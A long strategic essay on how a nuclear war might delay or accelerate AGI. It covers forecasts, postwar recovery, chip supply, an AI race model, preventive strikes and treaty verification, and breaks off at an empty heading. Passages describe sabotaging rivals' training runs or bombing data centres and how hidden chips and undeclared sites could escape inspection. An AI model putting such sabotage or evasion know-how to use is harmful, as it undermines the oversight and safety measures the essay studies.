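Allyn-Feuer and Sanders appear to have published the only explicit estimate of the chance that nuclear war delays AGI. In 2023 they gave a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear war between great powers by 2043, and a 70 per cent chance that such a war would delay "transformative" AGI (AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less) past that year. Together, these figures imply a 7 per cent chance that such a war happens and delays transformative AGI past 2043.

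Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached the 10 per cent by choosing a figure between forecasts of different events. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 45 per cent chance of a great-power war by 2043 and a 23 per cent chance of a third world war by 2050, but neither war had to be nuclear. A group of about 30 superforecasters and experts gave a 2 per cent chance that a nuclear war would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treated this as a lower bound, since a smaller nuclear war could also delay AGI. Their 10 per cent is a reasonable guess within the range from 2 to 23 per cent, but using the low figure would cut their result to 1.4 per cent and using the high one would raise it to 16.

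The 70 per cent depends mostly on the deadline. They assumed that if transformative AGI came by 2043, it would probably come in the last five years, so even a short delay could push it past that date. They advise anyone who expects it within five or ten years to substantially reduce the odds of a delay past 2043. If AGI would otherwise arrive in 2028, a war would have to delay it by 15 years to have that effect. The estimate also depends on the kind of war. They put the chance of a delay past 2043 at only 25 per cent if the war in Ukraine escalated to involve NATO.

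It is more useful to estimate the chance that a nuclear war comes before AGI and so delays it. A 10 per cent risk over 20 years is about 0.5 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of a great-power nuclear war before AGI is about 1 per cent if AGI would otherwise arrive at the end of 2028, and about 12 per cent if it would arrive in 2050. Both figures assume that the yearly risk stays constant, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves argue that visible progress towards AGI would make rivals more likely to attack.

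Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought a conventional war over Taiwan was a bigger threat to the schedule than a nuclear war. They estimated a 40 per cent chance of a severe war of any kind, and a 75 per cent chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past 2043. Together these give a 30 per cent chance of a delay caused by war, most of it from Taiwan. In a forum discussion of their paper, however, one participant guessed that an invasion of Taiwan had a 20 per cent chance of making transformative AGI by 2043 more likely, and a higher chance if the war started by about 2030.

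Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's wider forecast put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4 per cent, which now looks much too low. They got this figure by multiplying ten probabilities, one for each necessary step. A critic in the discussion under their paper asked what the 60 per cent for inventing the algorithms meant, and why they then multiplied it by the other factors. They also expected expensive or near-human AI to do little to speed up its own development, whereas METR now thinks AI is already speeding up Anthropic's work. Nobody can score the forecast until 2043, though, and transformative AGI as they define it requires cheap robots as well as capable software. Their estimate for nuclear war doesn't use most of the ten probabilities, so it could be right even if those are wrong, but it does rely on their late date for AGI.

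### Recovery after 1945

Japan and West Germany are the usual evidence that a ruined industrial country can recover quickly. Japan's output roughly halved at the end of the Second World War, and output per person regained its wartime peak in the mid-1950s. By 1960, Hiroshima had more people than before the bomb. West German industry produced less than half as much in 1947 as in 1936, but passed the 1936 level around 1950.

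Much of the delay in Germany's recovery came from tight price controls and a nearly worthless currency, which led people to barter and firms to hoard goods. In June 1948 the western occupiers introduced a new currency, and the German economic administration lifted many controls. Industrial output rose by about half in the next six months, mostly from factories that already existed. *Studies of Postdisaster Economic Recovery* (Hill 1987), a survey for the US government's emergency agency, applied the German case to recovery from a nuclear attack and concluded that planners should rely less on central administration and price controls than some had proposed.

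Germany and Japan had advantages in recovering from the Second World War that survivors of a major nuclear war might lack. The war killed roughly one German in ten and fewer than one Japanese in twenty, and much of Germany's industrial machinery survived the bombing. The United States was intact, and it supplied aid, a large market and technology to copy. That is one reason both economies grew faster in the 1950s than they had before the war.

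If a nuclear war spared one advanced economy, that country could help the others in the same way, and it might also build AGI itself. The relevant delay is to the first AGI anywhere, so the speed of recovery in the worst-hit countries may not matter if another country still has chips and electricity.

### What Cold War planners expected

From the 1950s to the 1980s, American researchers tried to model the economy after a nuclear attack. In 1963, Winter, at the RAND Corporation, described recovery as a race to rebuild production before survivors used up their stocks. Most of the models Hill reviewed gave optimistic results. In one, an attack killed 90 million Americans and destroyed over a third of the country's capital, but the survivors still had the living standards of the late 1950s. In another, national output returned to its pre-attack level within a decade of a heavy attack.

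There are good reasons to discount these results for AI. The models mostly assumed that money, property law and markets would keep working. Many also treated every product of an industry as interchangeable and measured an input's importance by its cost. A 1977 study of aluminium found that cost was a poor guide to importance, because some cheap inputs had no suitable substitute. A chip fab depends on many such inputs. One study calculated that, on top of a large attack, seven more weapons would create a bottleneck in petroleum, and three more would create one in instrument manufacturing. The number of weapons needed could be just as small for advanced chips, which depend on ASML's machines.

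In other models, physical capacity was not enough for the economy to recover. One from 1980 included people's psychological reactions, and its economy failed to recover once damage passed a threshold. Hill also complained that researchers had neglected foreign trade more than any other important topic. That neglect matters even more for AI, because no country makes advanced chips alone.

*The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), which the Office of Technology Assessment wrote for a Senate committee, was more cautious than most of the models. The Office expected conditions to keep getting worse for some time after the war, which suggests a pause of years in AI development even where many people survive. After a large Soviet attack, it thought, there would probably be enough equipment and scrap to work with, but the hardest problems would be organisational. People would hide their stocks for fear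 of confiscation, roads might be too dangerous for trade, and nobody would know who owned what. The country might even split into regions that fought each other.

If the survivors lost Winter's race to restore production before stocks ran out, consumption would fall to match production, which would depress production further. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this spiral could leave the United States with the economic equivalent of the Middle Ages. It warned that the same failure in the Soviet Union could kill as many people as the attack itself. It also thought a few million people could sustain "a reasonably modern economy" in favourable circumstances, but it was writing in 1979, so its idea of a modern economy did not include making AI chips.

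### Rebuilding industry from a low point

No industrial civilisation has collapsed everywhere and then rebuilt, so there is little evidence about the effects of the worst wars. Rodriguez studied whether people would survive a collapse and left the chance of long technological stagnation for later work. She expected damage to be uneven. Even if half of humanity died, she thought some regions would keep food, water and power systems running, and most of the experts she consulted agreed that a failure of every system everywhere was exceedingly unlikely. But that scenario assumed no damage to infrastructure and no climate cooling, so it is too mild for a major nuclear war.

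A billion survivors would be about as many people as lived in 1800. If each woman had four children who reached adulthood, the population would double every generation and reach eight billion in three. At the growth rates of the late Middle Ages, reaching eight billion would take about 2,000 years. The actual time would probably fall between these, but the population might never fully recover. Many survivors would come from countries where people have one or two children, and family sizes tend to change slowly. If living standards recovered quickly, birth rates might soon fall again, and the population could peak well below today's level.

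A small population could still make computer chips, since the United States had only about 200 million people when Intel sold the first commercial microprocessor in 1971. The most advanced chips would be harder to make because a leading chip factory can cost over 20 billion dollars, which its owner recovers by selling to customers all over the world. A billion poor people would buy far fewer phones and computers, so manufacturers would probably start with older designs, which need much more electricity for the same work. Small markets are a strong reason to expect growth closer to 1.3-fold than fivefold.

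Fuel would be harder to get than it was for the first industrial countries. They began with coal near the surface and later drilled shallow oil wells, many of which have run dry. But known coal reserves would last for more than a century at today's rate of use, and a smaller population would burn less. Survivors could also salvage refined steel, copper and aluminium from ruined cities, and some dams would still generate power. Fuel depletion would probably make recovery harder without preventing it.

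The best reason to expect AI to be developed faster the second time is that survivors would know what to aim for. It took 75 years to get from the first transistor in 1947 to Nvidia's H100 in 2022. Survivors with textbooks, old chips to examine and copies of AI models could avoid many of the dead ends. They would also know that training large neural networks on huge amounts of text works, which few researchers believed 20 years ago.

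Written knowledge wouldn't replace the engineers who know how to tune a chip factory, and after a 30-year pause most of them would be dead or too old to work. A long pause would therefore also slow the growth that followed. If survivors restarted chipmaking within ten years, they could still learn from people who had done it.

### A range for each kind of war

The ranges below are judgements based on the formula and evidence above. They cover how long a nuclear war would delay the first AGI anywhere, assuming the war comes before AGI.

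| Kind of war | Pause | Compute that survives | Later growth per year | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited nuclear use | 0–1 years | Over 90% | 2× to 5× | 0–4 years |
| Large exchange | 2–10 years | 10–50% | 1.3× to 2× | 3–25 years |
| Nuclear-winter war | 10–50 years | 0.1–10% | 1.3× to 2× | 15–100 years, possibly much longer |

For limited nuclear use, the formula gives a delay of about a year at most. The upper end of the range allows for a conflict that closes Taiwan's fabs or scares off investors for several years. It also allows for strikes on the United States, since the Office of Technology Assessment thought that even a "limited" attack could do economic damage unprecedented in American experience. Advanced AI could also arrive slightly sooner if the shock leads governments to spend more on it.

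In a large nuclear exchange, the length of the delay depends mainly on which countries stay out of the war. If a war between Russia and NATO left China and the East Asian chip factories intact, the delay could be close to three years. If the United States, China and Taiwan all suffered heavy damage, it could be 20 years or more. The upper end of these estimates allows for the possibility that AGI needs about ten times as much compute as the world had before the war.

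The range for a nuclear-winter war is the least certain. Its lower end depends on at least one region keeping its industry going through the cold years and restarting chipmaking soon afterwards. A century is plausible if chipmaking skills are lost and survivors have to rebuild the industry from books. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought even a delay of decades would leave time for transformative AGI before 2100, unless people permanently lost the ability or the desire to build it. Such a loss is possible after the worst famines, but there is no good way to estimate its probability.

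## Whether the surviving powers would race harder

How quickly survivors rebuilt AI would depend partly on how hard their governments tried. Brian Tomasik argues in an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk that wars tend to bring public money for new technology, a willingness to take risks to get it first, and hostility that makes cooperation difficult. He expects governments to build AGI, or at least to control whoever does, so he thinks a war would make AGI projects faster and less careful.

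Tomasik's main evidence is the history of nuclear weapons. The Second World War produced the Manhattan Project, which employed over 130,000 people and cost about $26 billion in 2013 dollars. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China built their bombs during the Cold War. India's programme grew out of its conflict with China, Pakistan's grew out of its defeat by India in 1971, and Israel's grew out of its conflicts with its neighbours.

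Looking only at countries that built the bomb leaves out the wartime projects that failed. Germany had good physicists and a head start, but in 1942 its leaders judged that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and they never gave the project industrial resources. Japan's projects also stayed small. War seems to speed up work that leaders expect to be finished in time to use, so a government at war would probably fund AGI only if it thought AGI was at most a few years away.

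### What wartime research needed

The best evidence on crash research comes from the US Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran most American civilian research for the Second World War and started the work that became the Manhattan Project. *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) describes how the office grew from a one-page proposal in 1940 to an agency with 1,500 staff. Its yearly budget rose from $6.2 million to $142.5 million in two years. Because speed mattered more than economy, it often paid several teams to try rival solutions to a problem, and the government supported factories before anyone knew which method would work.

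This approach was very good at scaling up things that already worked. American output of natural penicillin rose about 1,500-fold between June 1943 and June 1945. The agency did less well when it needed a discovery. Its attempt to synthesise penicillin failed. It also supported tests of more than 14,000 compounds against malaria, but the drug troops took was one that German chemists had developed before the war. There was little time for basic research, so scientists mostly applied what they already knew. A wartime programme could speed up AGI a great deal if AGI needs only more compute and known methods, but the effect would probably be much smaller if it needs new ideas.

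There is also evidence for the greater tolerance of risk. Some of the agency's medical researchers experimented on prisoners in ways that were questionable even by the standards of the time. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor, which had no radiation shield, under the stands of a football field in Chicago.

But Gross and Sampat point out that the American economy was working at full capacity, "unlike in Britain or Germany". The country also had time to prepare before it entered the war, and a stock of basic science to draw on. No one knows how much the same agency would have achieved without them. In a later version of the paper, *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat again warn against generalising from this war to other settings.

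The agency's work was also concentrated in a few places. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology alone received 23 per cent of its research money, and three states (Massachusetts, California and New York) received 74 per cent of the money for weapons research. Nuclear attacks on a few cities could have ended much of this work. If a country's laboratories survive, a wartime programme can have effects long after the fighting ends. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, found that the agency's spending created clusters of technology firms whose effects lasted until at least the 1970s.

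Countries that suffered more damage had mixed results. British scientists concluded in 1941 that an atomic bomb was feasible, but Britain was under air attack and had little industry to spare, so in 1943 it joined the American project. Germany built thousands of V-2 rockets while under heavy bombing. It moved production into tunnels and used prisoners from the concentration camp complex there, where about 20,000 prisoners died.

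The Soviet Union is the strongest case for Tomasik's view. It lost about 27 million people in the Second World War and had a severe famine in 1946 and 1947, yet it tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. A ruthless enough government can race while its people starve. But Soviet spies had supplied the American design, and the factories in and beyond the Urals had stayed out of Germany's reach. A large nuclear exchange might leave no industrial region safe, and the most advanced chips need suppliers in several countries, so no single government could get them made just by ordering its own industry to do it.

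Public money might also add less to AI than it did to nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4 per cent of American output. In 2026 the largest American technology companies planned to spend five times that share on computing. If a war ruined those companies, a government could match the Manhattan Project's share of output and still spend much less on AI than the companies had in peacetime. It could also spend much more, since American spending on the Second World War peaked at around 40 per cent of output.

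### A model of the race

Even if the survivors spent less on AI, they might take fewer precautions. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model this danger as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

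A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is *ε*/*n*. No team wants to change its safety level once the gain equals the cost, which gives:

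*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

chance of disaster = 1 − *µ* / (*en*)

If *µ* is at least as large as *en*, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero. Otherwise, more teams or more enmity makes a disaster more likely. A larger *µ* makes it less likely, because when capabilities differ widely, skipping precautions seldom changes who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve two other versions, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which it knows every team's. A war could change all three quantities in the model. It would probably reduce the number of teams and increase the enmity between them. If it left the survivors with similarly small stocks of chips, it would also narrow the range of capabilities, *µ*. The table assumes that a war cuts the number of teams from four to two and raises enmity from 0.25 to 1. The last column also assumes that *µ* falls from 0.8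 to 0.4. Nobody has measured enmity on the model's scale, so the numbers only illustrate how the model works.

| What the teams know | Risk before the war | Fewer teams, more enmity | The same, with closer capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| Only their own | 63% | 73% | 87% |
| Everyone's | 46% | 73% | 87% |

The war raises the risk in every row, even though it removes half the teams, because enmity quadruples. In the simplest version, the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so halving the teams would cancel only a doubling of enmity.

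If the war leaves only one team, the formulas no longer apply, because they assume at least one rival. A team without rivals gains nothing by cutting precautions, so it chooses total safety and the risk falls to zero.

That result is too optimistic. The model assumes that any team can make its AI completely safe if it goes slowly enough, and it includes no reason to hurry except competition. A lone survivor might rush to restore its economy, or to finish before a defeated enemy recovers. Large projects can also continue after the fear that started them has passed. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany had no bomb, but the Manhattan Project went on, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left it for reasons of conscience.

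In the model, a disaster is least likely when teams know nothing about anyone's capability. A war that destroyed satellites, spy networks and scientific exchanges would not necessarily make the race safer, though, because teams in the model still know how many rivals they have and how capable those rivals could be. Real governments can get this badly wrong. During the Second World War, American physicists worked quickly because they feared a German bomb that was nowhere near completion. Armstrong and colleagues also leave out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Some leaders might well feel that way after a nuclear war.

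Fear of another catastrophe might not slow the race either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares an AGI race with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a state strikes first only if the prize is worth more than

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

where *I* is the cost of acting, *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used in reply, and *D* is the damage if that fails. If *D* is 100, *π* is 0.9 and the cost of acting is negligible, the prize must be worth about 11. At *π* = 0.5 it must be worth 100. People who had lived through a nuclear war would probably put *D* very high, and so be slower to attack. In the paper's AGI race, however, waiting doesn't make a catastrophe less likely, because the rival carries on regardless. Survivors could therefore be frightened of another nuclear war and still race for AGI. The argument assumes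 that whoever gets AGI first will dominate everyone else completely, which seems doubtful if the losers still have nuclear weapons.

### Who would be left to compete

An AI race is most likely to speed up after limited nuclear use, because governments and industry would be intact and rival governments would fear each other much more. The Korean War is a rough precedent. It left American factories untouched, and American military spending nearly tripled as a share of the economy between 1950 and 1953. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that many Americans already believe they are in a race, but that China does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) first. Limited nuclear use could lead China to try, which would intensify the race.

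After a major nuclear war, the outcome would depend on who still had chips, electricity and a working government.

A clear victory over another great power would be hard to achieve, because even a few surviving warheads could ruin the winner's largest cities. If one country did win clearly, it might develop AI more slowly. The United States was the only nuclear power in 1947, and it had just 13 bombs. Production grew as relations with the Soviet Union worsened, and five months after the first Soviet test President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. That fits the race model fairly well. But the United States also let the Soviet Union catch up, so a victor can't be sure of remaining without rivals unless it is willing to stop everyone else by force.

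In the race model, a war that leaves one power far ahead could make the race safer, even if the rivals hate each other more. When all the competitors know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader is ahead by 0.1 before the war and enmity is 0.5, its safety level is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. If the war increases its lead to 0.9 and doubles enmity to 1, its safety level rises to 0.9 and the risk falls to 10 per cent.

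Two crippled rivals might also go on fighting. In its 1954 statement on defence, the British government called this "broken-backed" warfare. It expected a short period of intense atomic attacks, followed by a less intense war with the remaining forces, perhaps mostly at sea. Planners lost interest in the idea as hydrogen bombs made the opening attacks look more decisive. It is still worth considering for AI because the National Academies committee thought each side would probably fire only about half its warheads.

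If fighting continued after the nuclear exchange, in what is called a broken-backed war, governments would want AI that helped them immediately, such as software to guide drones, read satellite images or plan food distribution. Existing models can do some of this on a small number of chips. A large AGI project would be harder to justify, because it would use electricity that the army also needed and might not produce anything useful for years. It would also be an obvious target, since a data centre that uses as much power as a city is difficult to hide. Both sides would be hostile enough to race but would probably lack the resources. The danger of a race would grow if the fighting faded and industry recovered while the two sides remained hostile.

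If the United States and China fought a nuclear war, the countries that stayed out might together end up with more compute than either. Suppose the war destroyed 90 per cent of the American chips and 30 per cent of the Chinese ones. On Epoch AI's figures, each country would be left with about 7 per cent of the world's prewar compute, erasing a sevenfold American lead. The rest of the world would still have its 18 per cent, more than the two combined.

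That 18 per cent would be split among several countries, most with little reason for enmity towards each other. In the race model, low enmity could offset the added risk from having more teams. These countries might also recruit the combatants' surviving engineers. After 1945 the United States brought over more than 1,500 German and Austrian specialists, and in October 1946 the Soviet Union took more than 2,000 in a single operation. If the war were between Russia and NATO, China could be the main outsider. With no close rival, it might have time to be careful, though it might also hurry to finish before the United States recovered.

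After a war that caused a nuclear winter, there might be no AI race for decades. The competitors would be whichever states eventually restarted chipmaking, and these might not be the states that had fought the war.

### Starting a war to stop a rival's AI

An AI race could also cause a nuclear war. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained why rational states sometimes fight even though a peaceful deal would leave both better off. One reason is that a rising state can't credibly promise not to use its future strength. A state that expects AI to give a rival overwhelming power may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a chance.

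Hendrycks and colleagues expect such states to turn to sabotage. They describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals would disable any project that a country used to try to dominate through AI, with methods ranging from cyberattacks that quietly spoil a training run to missile strikes on data centres. They think the threat could keep the peace, as nuclear deterrence has, if states agreed on what would provoke an attack and built data centres far from cities. A strike on a remote data centre would kill fewer people, but that might make it more tempting.

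Their historical examples are Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and American discussions in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place. Israel did bomb reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country could answer with nuclear weapons.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. Many policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction, and an attacker couldn't be sure of destroying the whole programme. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think preventive war would be especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A race for AI also raises the stakes of the dispute over Taiwan, which could already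 lead to war.

Misjudgement might also cause a war. AI capabilities are harder to measure than missile stockpiles, so each side might think it is stronger and expect to win. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of the same authors, adds that AI could help a state find its enemy's nuclear weapons, and that autonomous weapons could attack the enemy's nuclear control systems. States that feared this would have to take even ambiguous signs of an attack seriously.

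### Whether AI would end nuclear deterrence

A state has much less reason to start a war over AI if its own nuclear weapons will still protect it after it loses the race. That protection depends on its "second-strike capability", the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and inflict terrible damage in return. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that AI is unlikely to take this ability away.

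An attacker would have to destroy all of the enemy's weapons at once, cut the links between leaders and their forces, or build missile defences that almost nothing could get through. Submarines are especially hard to find because they hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and other ships are noisy. AI could combine faint signals from many kinds of sensor, but the defender could use decoys, jam the sensors and build quieter submarines. A single submarine that escaped could carry up to 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. The attacker also couldn't rehearse the whole operation without looking as if it were starting a war.

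Communications may be a weaker point, since AI is already useful for hacking. But some nuclear powers have planned for losing contact with their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders.

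Winter-Levy and Lalwani are less confident about a very fast rise in AI capability. If one state's AI improved faster than its rivals could adapt, the rivals' weapons might be exposed for a time. Those rivals might not know it, because better analysis of existing intelligence data leaves no visible trace. There is a partial precedent from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough to destroy them all.

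Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider whether nuclear deterrence will survive AGI. If it does, the winner of the AGI race will not rule the world, although it could win more wars in places its rivals won't risk nuclear war to defend. If AGI threatens deterrence, weaker states may protect themselves in dangerous ways, such as letting more officers launch weapons, installing systems that fire automatically, or threatening to explode a hidden stockpile and cause a nuclear winter.

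The technical case that deterrence will survive looks strong if AI progresses gradually. But it gives less assurance that war will be avoided, because leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thought its submarines were about to become detectable would have the same motive to attack as if it were right.

Deterrence may also be weaker after a major nuclear war, because states would have fewer weapons left to hide. Suppose an AI system has an 80 per cent chance of finding any one submarine, independently of the others. It would find all 12 submarines in an undamaged fleet about 7 per cent of the time. If only two survived the war, it would find both 64 per cent of the time. In practice the chances would not be independent, since a breakthrough in finding one submarine would help find the rest. Still, two damaged powers might have more reason than before the war to fear what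 each other's AI could do.

### Why a war over AI would be different

An accidental nuclear war could start at any time, but a war to stop a rival's AI would probably start when AGI looked close. If a nuclear war happens before AGI, it is therefore disproportionately likely to happen shortly before. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is ten years away, that the risk of nuclear war from other causes is 0.5 per cent a year, and that fear of AI adds 3 per cent a year in the last two years. The total risk over the decade is then about 11 per cent, and nearly two thirds of it falls in those two years. The 3 per cent is invented, but any large rise in risk near the end would also concentrate the risk there.

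The targets would also depend on how the war started. After a false alarm, commanders would probably follow existing plans to strike missile silos, bases and government centres. Data centres would be damaged if they were near those targets, as many in northern Virginia are, and would shut down if they lost power. In a war over AI, data centres would be among the first targets, and chip factories and researchers might be too. An attacker could target all 86 sites in Epoch AI's database with fewer warheads than the National Academies committee assumed for a regional war. Such a war could destroy more AI capacity than an accidental war of the same size while killing fewer people. The attackers might use conventional missiles at first and turn to nuclear weapons later if the fighting escalated.

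However, a war shortly before AGI would leave the survivors with less left to do than an earlier one. The methods would be largely known, and the last models before the war might be good enough to help design their successors. An attacker that destroyed every large data centre but missed one copy of the model weights might delay AGI by only a few years. An accidental war ten years before AGI could interrupt research that still had far to go.

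The state under attack would also have a strong reason to finish developing advanced AI as soon as possible. If enough of its hardware survived, it might move its best model to a protected site, drop the remaining safety tests and use the model in the war. Of the ways a nuclear war could affect AI, this is closest to what Tomasik feared, because the money, the hostility and most of the technology would already exist. If the attack wrecked both sides' programmes, the lead would pass to whichever country still had chips and had stayed out of the fighting.

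## Whether states could agree on AI rules after the war

Rivals sometimes agree to limit an arms race even while they fear each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. A nuclear war could make a similar agreement on AI easier or harder to reach. It would undo few existing agreements, because in late 2026 the great powers had no binding limits on each other's AI and very few left on nuclear weapons.

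### Diplomacy in late 2026

According to Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the main limits of New START, which lapsed in February, while negotiators worked on a replacement, but Donald Trump refused. In May, the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended their review conference without a consensus. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, recounts that the chair cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles and still couldn't get everyone to accept it.

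On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no date, no numerical limits and no way to check compliance. Putin acknowledged that nobody would have to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Their three countries had already used the same words about nuclear war in a January 2022 statement with Britain and France. The five countries have held talks since 2010 without measurable progress on arms control.

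American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024. In September 2026 the two countries held the first AI dialogue within their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They then agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to meet again by November. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces statements in which both governments said the purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

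After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But the two governments left this out of every written statement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

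None of this restricts how powerful an AI system a country may build. A war would probably end the talks between the countries that fought, but governments could restart them fairly easily. The bigger loss would be any stronger agreement they might otherwise have reached before somebody built AGI.

### What an AI agreement would need

To cap the compute in any one training run, or to ban the largest runs until they knew how to make them safe, states would need governments that can keep promises, a way to count chips and inspect data centres, and penalties strong enough to deter cheating.

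| Requirement | Limited nuclear use | Large exchange | Nuclear-winter war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments able to commit | Yes, though more hostile | Doubtful in the worst-hit countries | Unknown, since some states may collapse |
| Counting chips | Much as now | Easier for new chips, harder for old ones | Few new chips, while old ones wear out |
| Inspecting data centres | Possible if both sides allow it | Dangerous where order has broken down | Dangerous at first, with few large sites to inspect |
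| Penalties | Trade sanctions and chip bans | Little trade left to cut off | Mainly food, fuel and force |

Governments find it hard to commit to agreements even in peacetime. Perry World House warns that polarised politics in Western democracies and strongman rule elsewhere could each prevent treaties or stop governments from carrying them out. The same governments would still be in charge after limited nuclear use, but after a large exchange, a surviving cabinet might not control its own army, or a data centre in a region that no longer obeyed it. War could simplify agreement in one respect, because governments would probably have taken over much of the AI industry's hardware and would need the consent of fewer companies.

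Counting new chips would be easier after a war that destroyed most of the factories, because inspectors could watch every exit of the two or three that remained. Existing chips would be harder to count, because nobody has a complete register of them and a war would give every owner a plausible excuse for missing ones. Earlier figures from Stanford and Epoch AI imply that the United States has the equivalent of about 12 million Nvidia H100 chips. If American officials reported that a war had destroyed 90 per cent of them when it had destroyed 85 per cent, about 600,000 would be missing from the count, nearly 40 times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.

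If the world had stopped making chips, an agreement on AI could become easier to verify each year, until someone opened a new chip factory. Hidden chips would matter less over time because they would wear out with use, though chips in storage would last longer.

Inspectors also need to know what the declared chips are being used for. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors would take records from a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to show which permitted training run had produced them. If 1 per cent of the chips at a site were working on a banned run, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The method can't detect chips at undeclared sites. Satellites might find a large secret site by its heat and power lines, especially in a country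 that was short of electricity, where it would stand out more. Inspectors would still have to get inside.

Inspectors might not be welcome. China has far fewer warheads than Russia or the United States and relies on secrecy to protect them, and Portal Obronny argues that openness would show an enemy where to strike. A list of data centres would be just as useful to an attacker. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Perry World House cites, think arms control is so rare because monitoring that is good enough to prove compliance may also be good enough to help plan an attack. A government that had just lost cities to a nuclear strike would probably worry about this more than any government does now.

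Whether cheating pays depends on the chance of detection as well as the penalty. Let *B* be the benefit of cheating successfully, *P* the penalty for a cheat who gets caught, and *d* the chance that inspectors detect the cheating in time to stop it. Cheating doesn't pay if *dP* is greater than (1 − *d*)*B*, which means that:

*d* > *B* / (*B* + *P*)

If a country would lose three times as much from sanctions as it could gain by cheating, a 25 per cent chance of being caught is enough to deter it. The chance must rise to 80 per cent if a war has ended most trade and sanctions would take away only a quarter as much as the country could gain. A war could easily weaken penalties and make cheating harder to detect. Countries with food to spare would have strong leverage over hungry ones, but they might be unwilling to starve people to punish a banned training run. A country harmed by the cheating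 could also bomb the offender's data centre, but that would risk starting another war.

States would give up very little by agreeing to a limit they did not expect to reach for years. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that China might accept a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers because it is unlikely to exceed that number anyway. Similarly, a country left with 1 per cent of its pre-war compute could accept a cap at the pre-war level without giving anything up for years. The cap would not test the country's commitment until it had recovered enough to want more compute than the cap allowed.

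### When disaster brought states together

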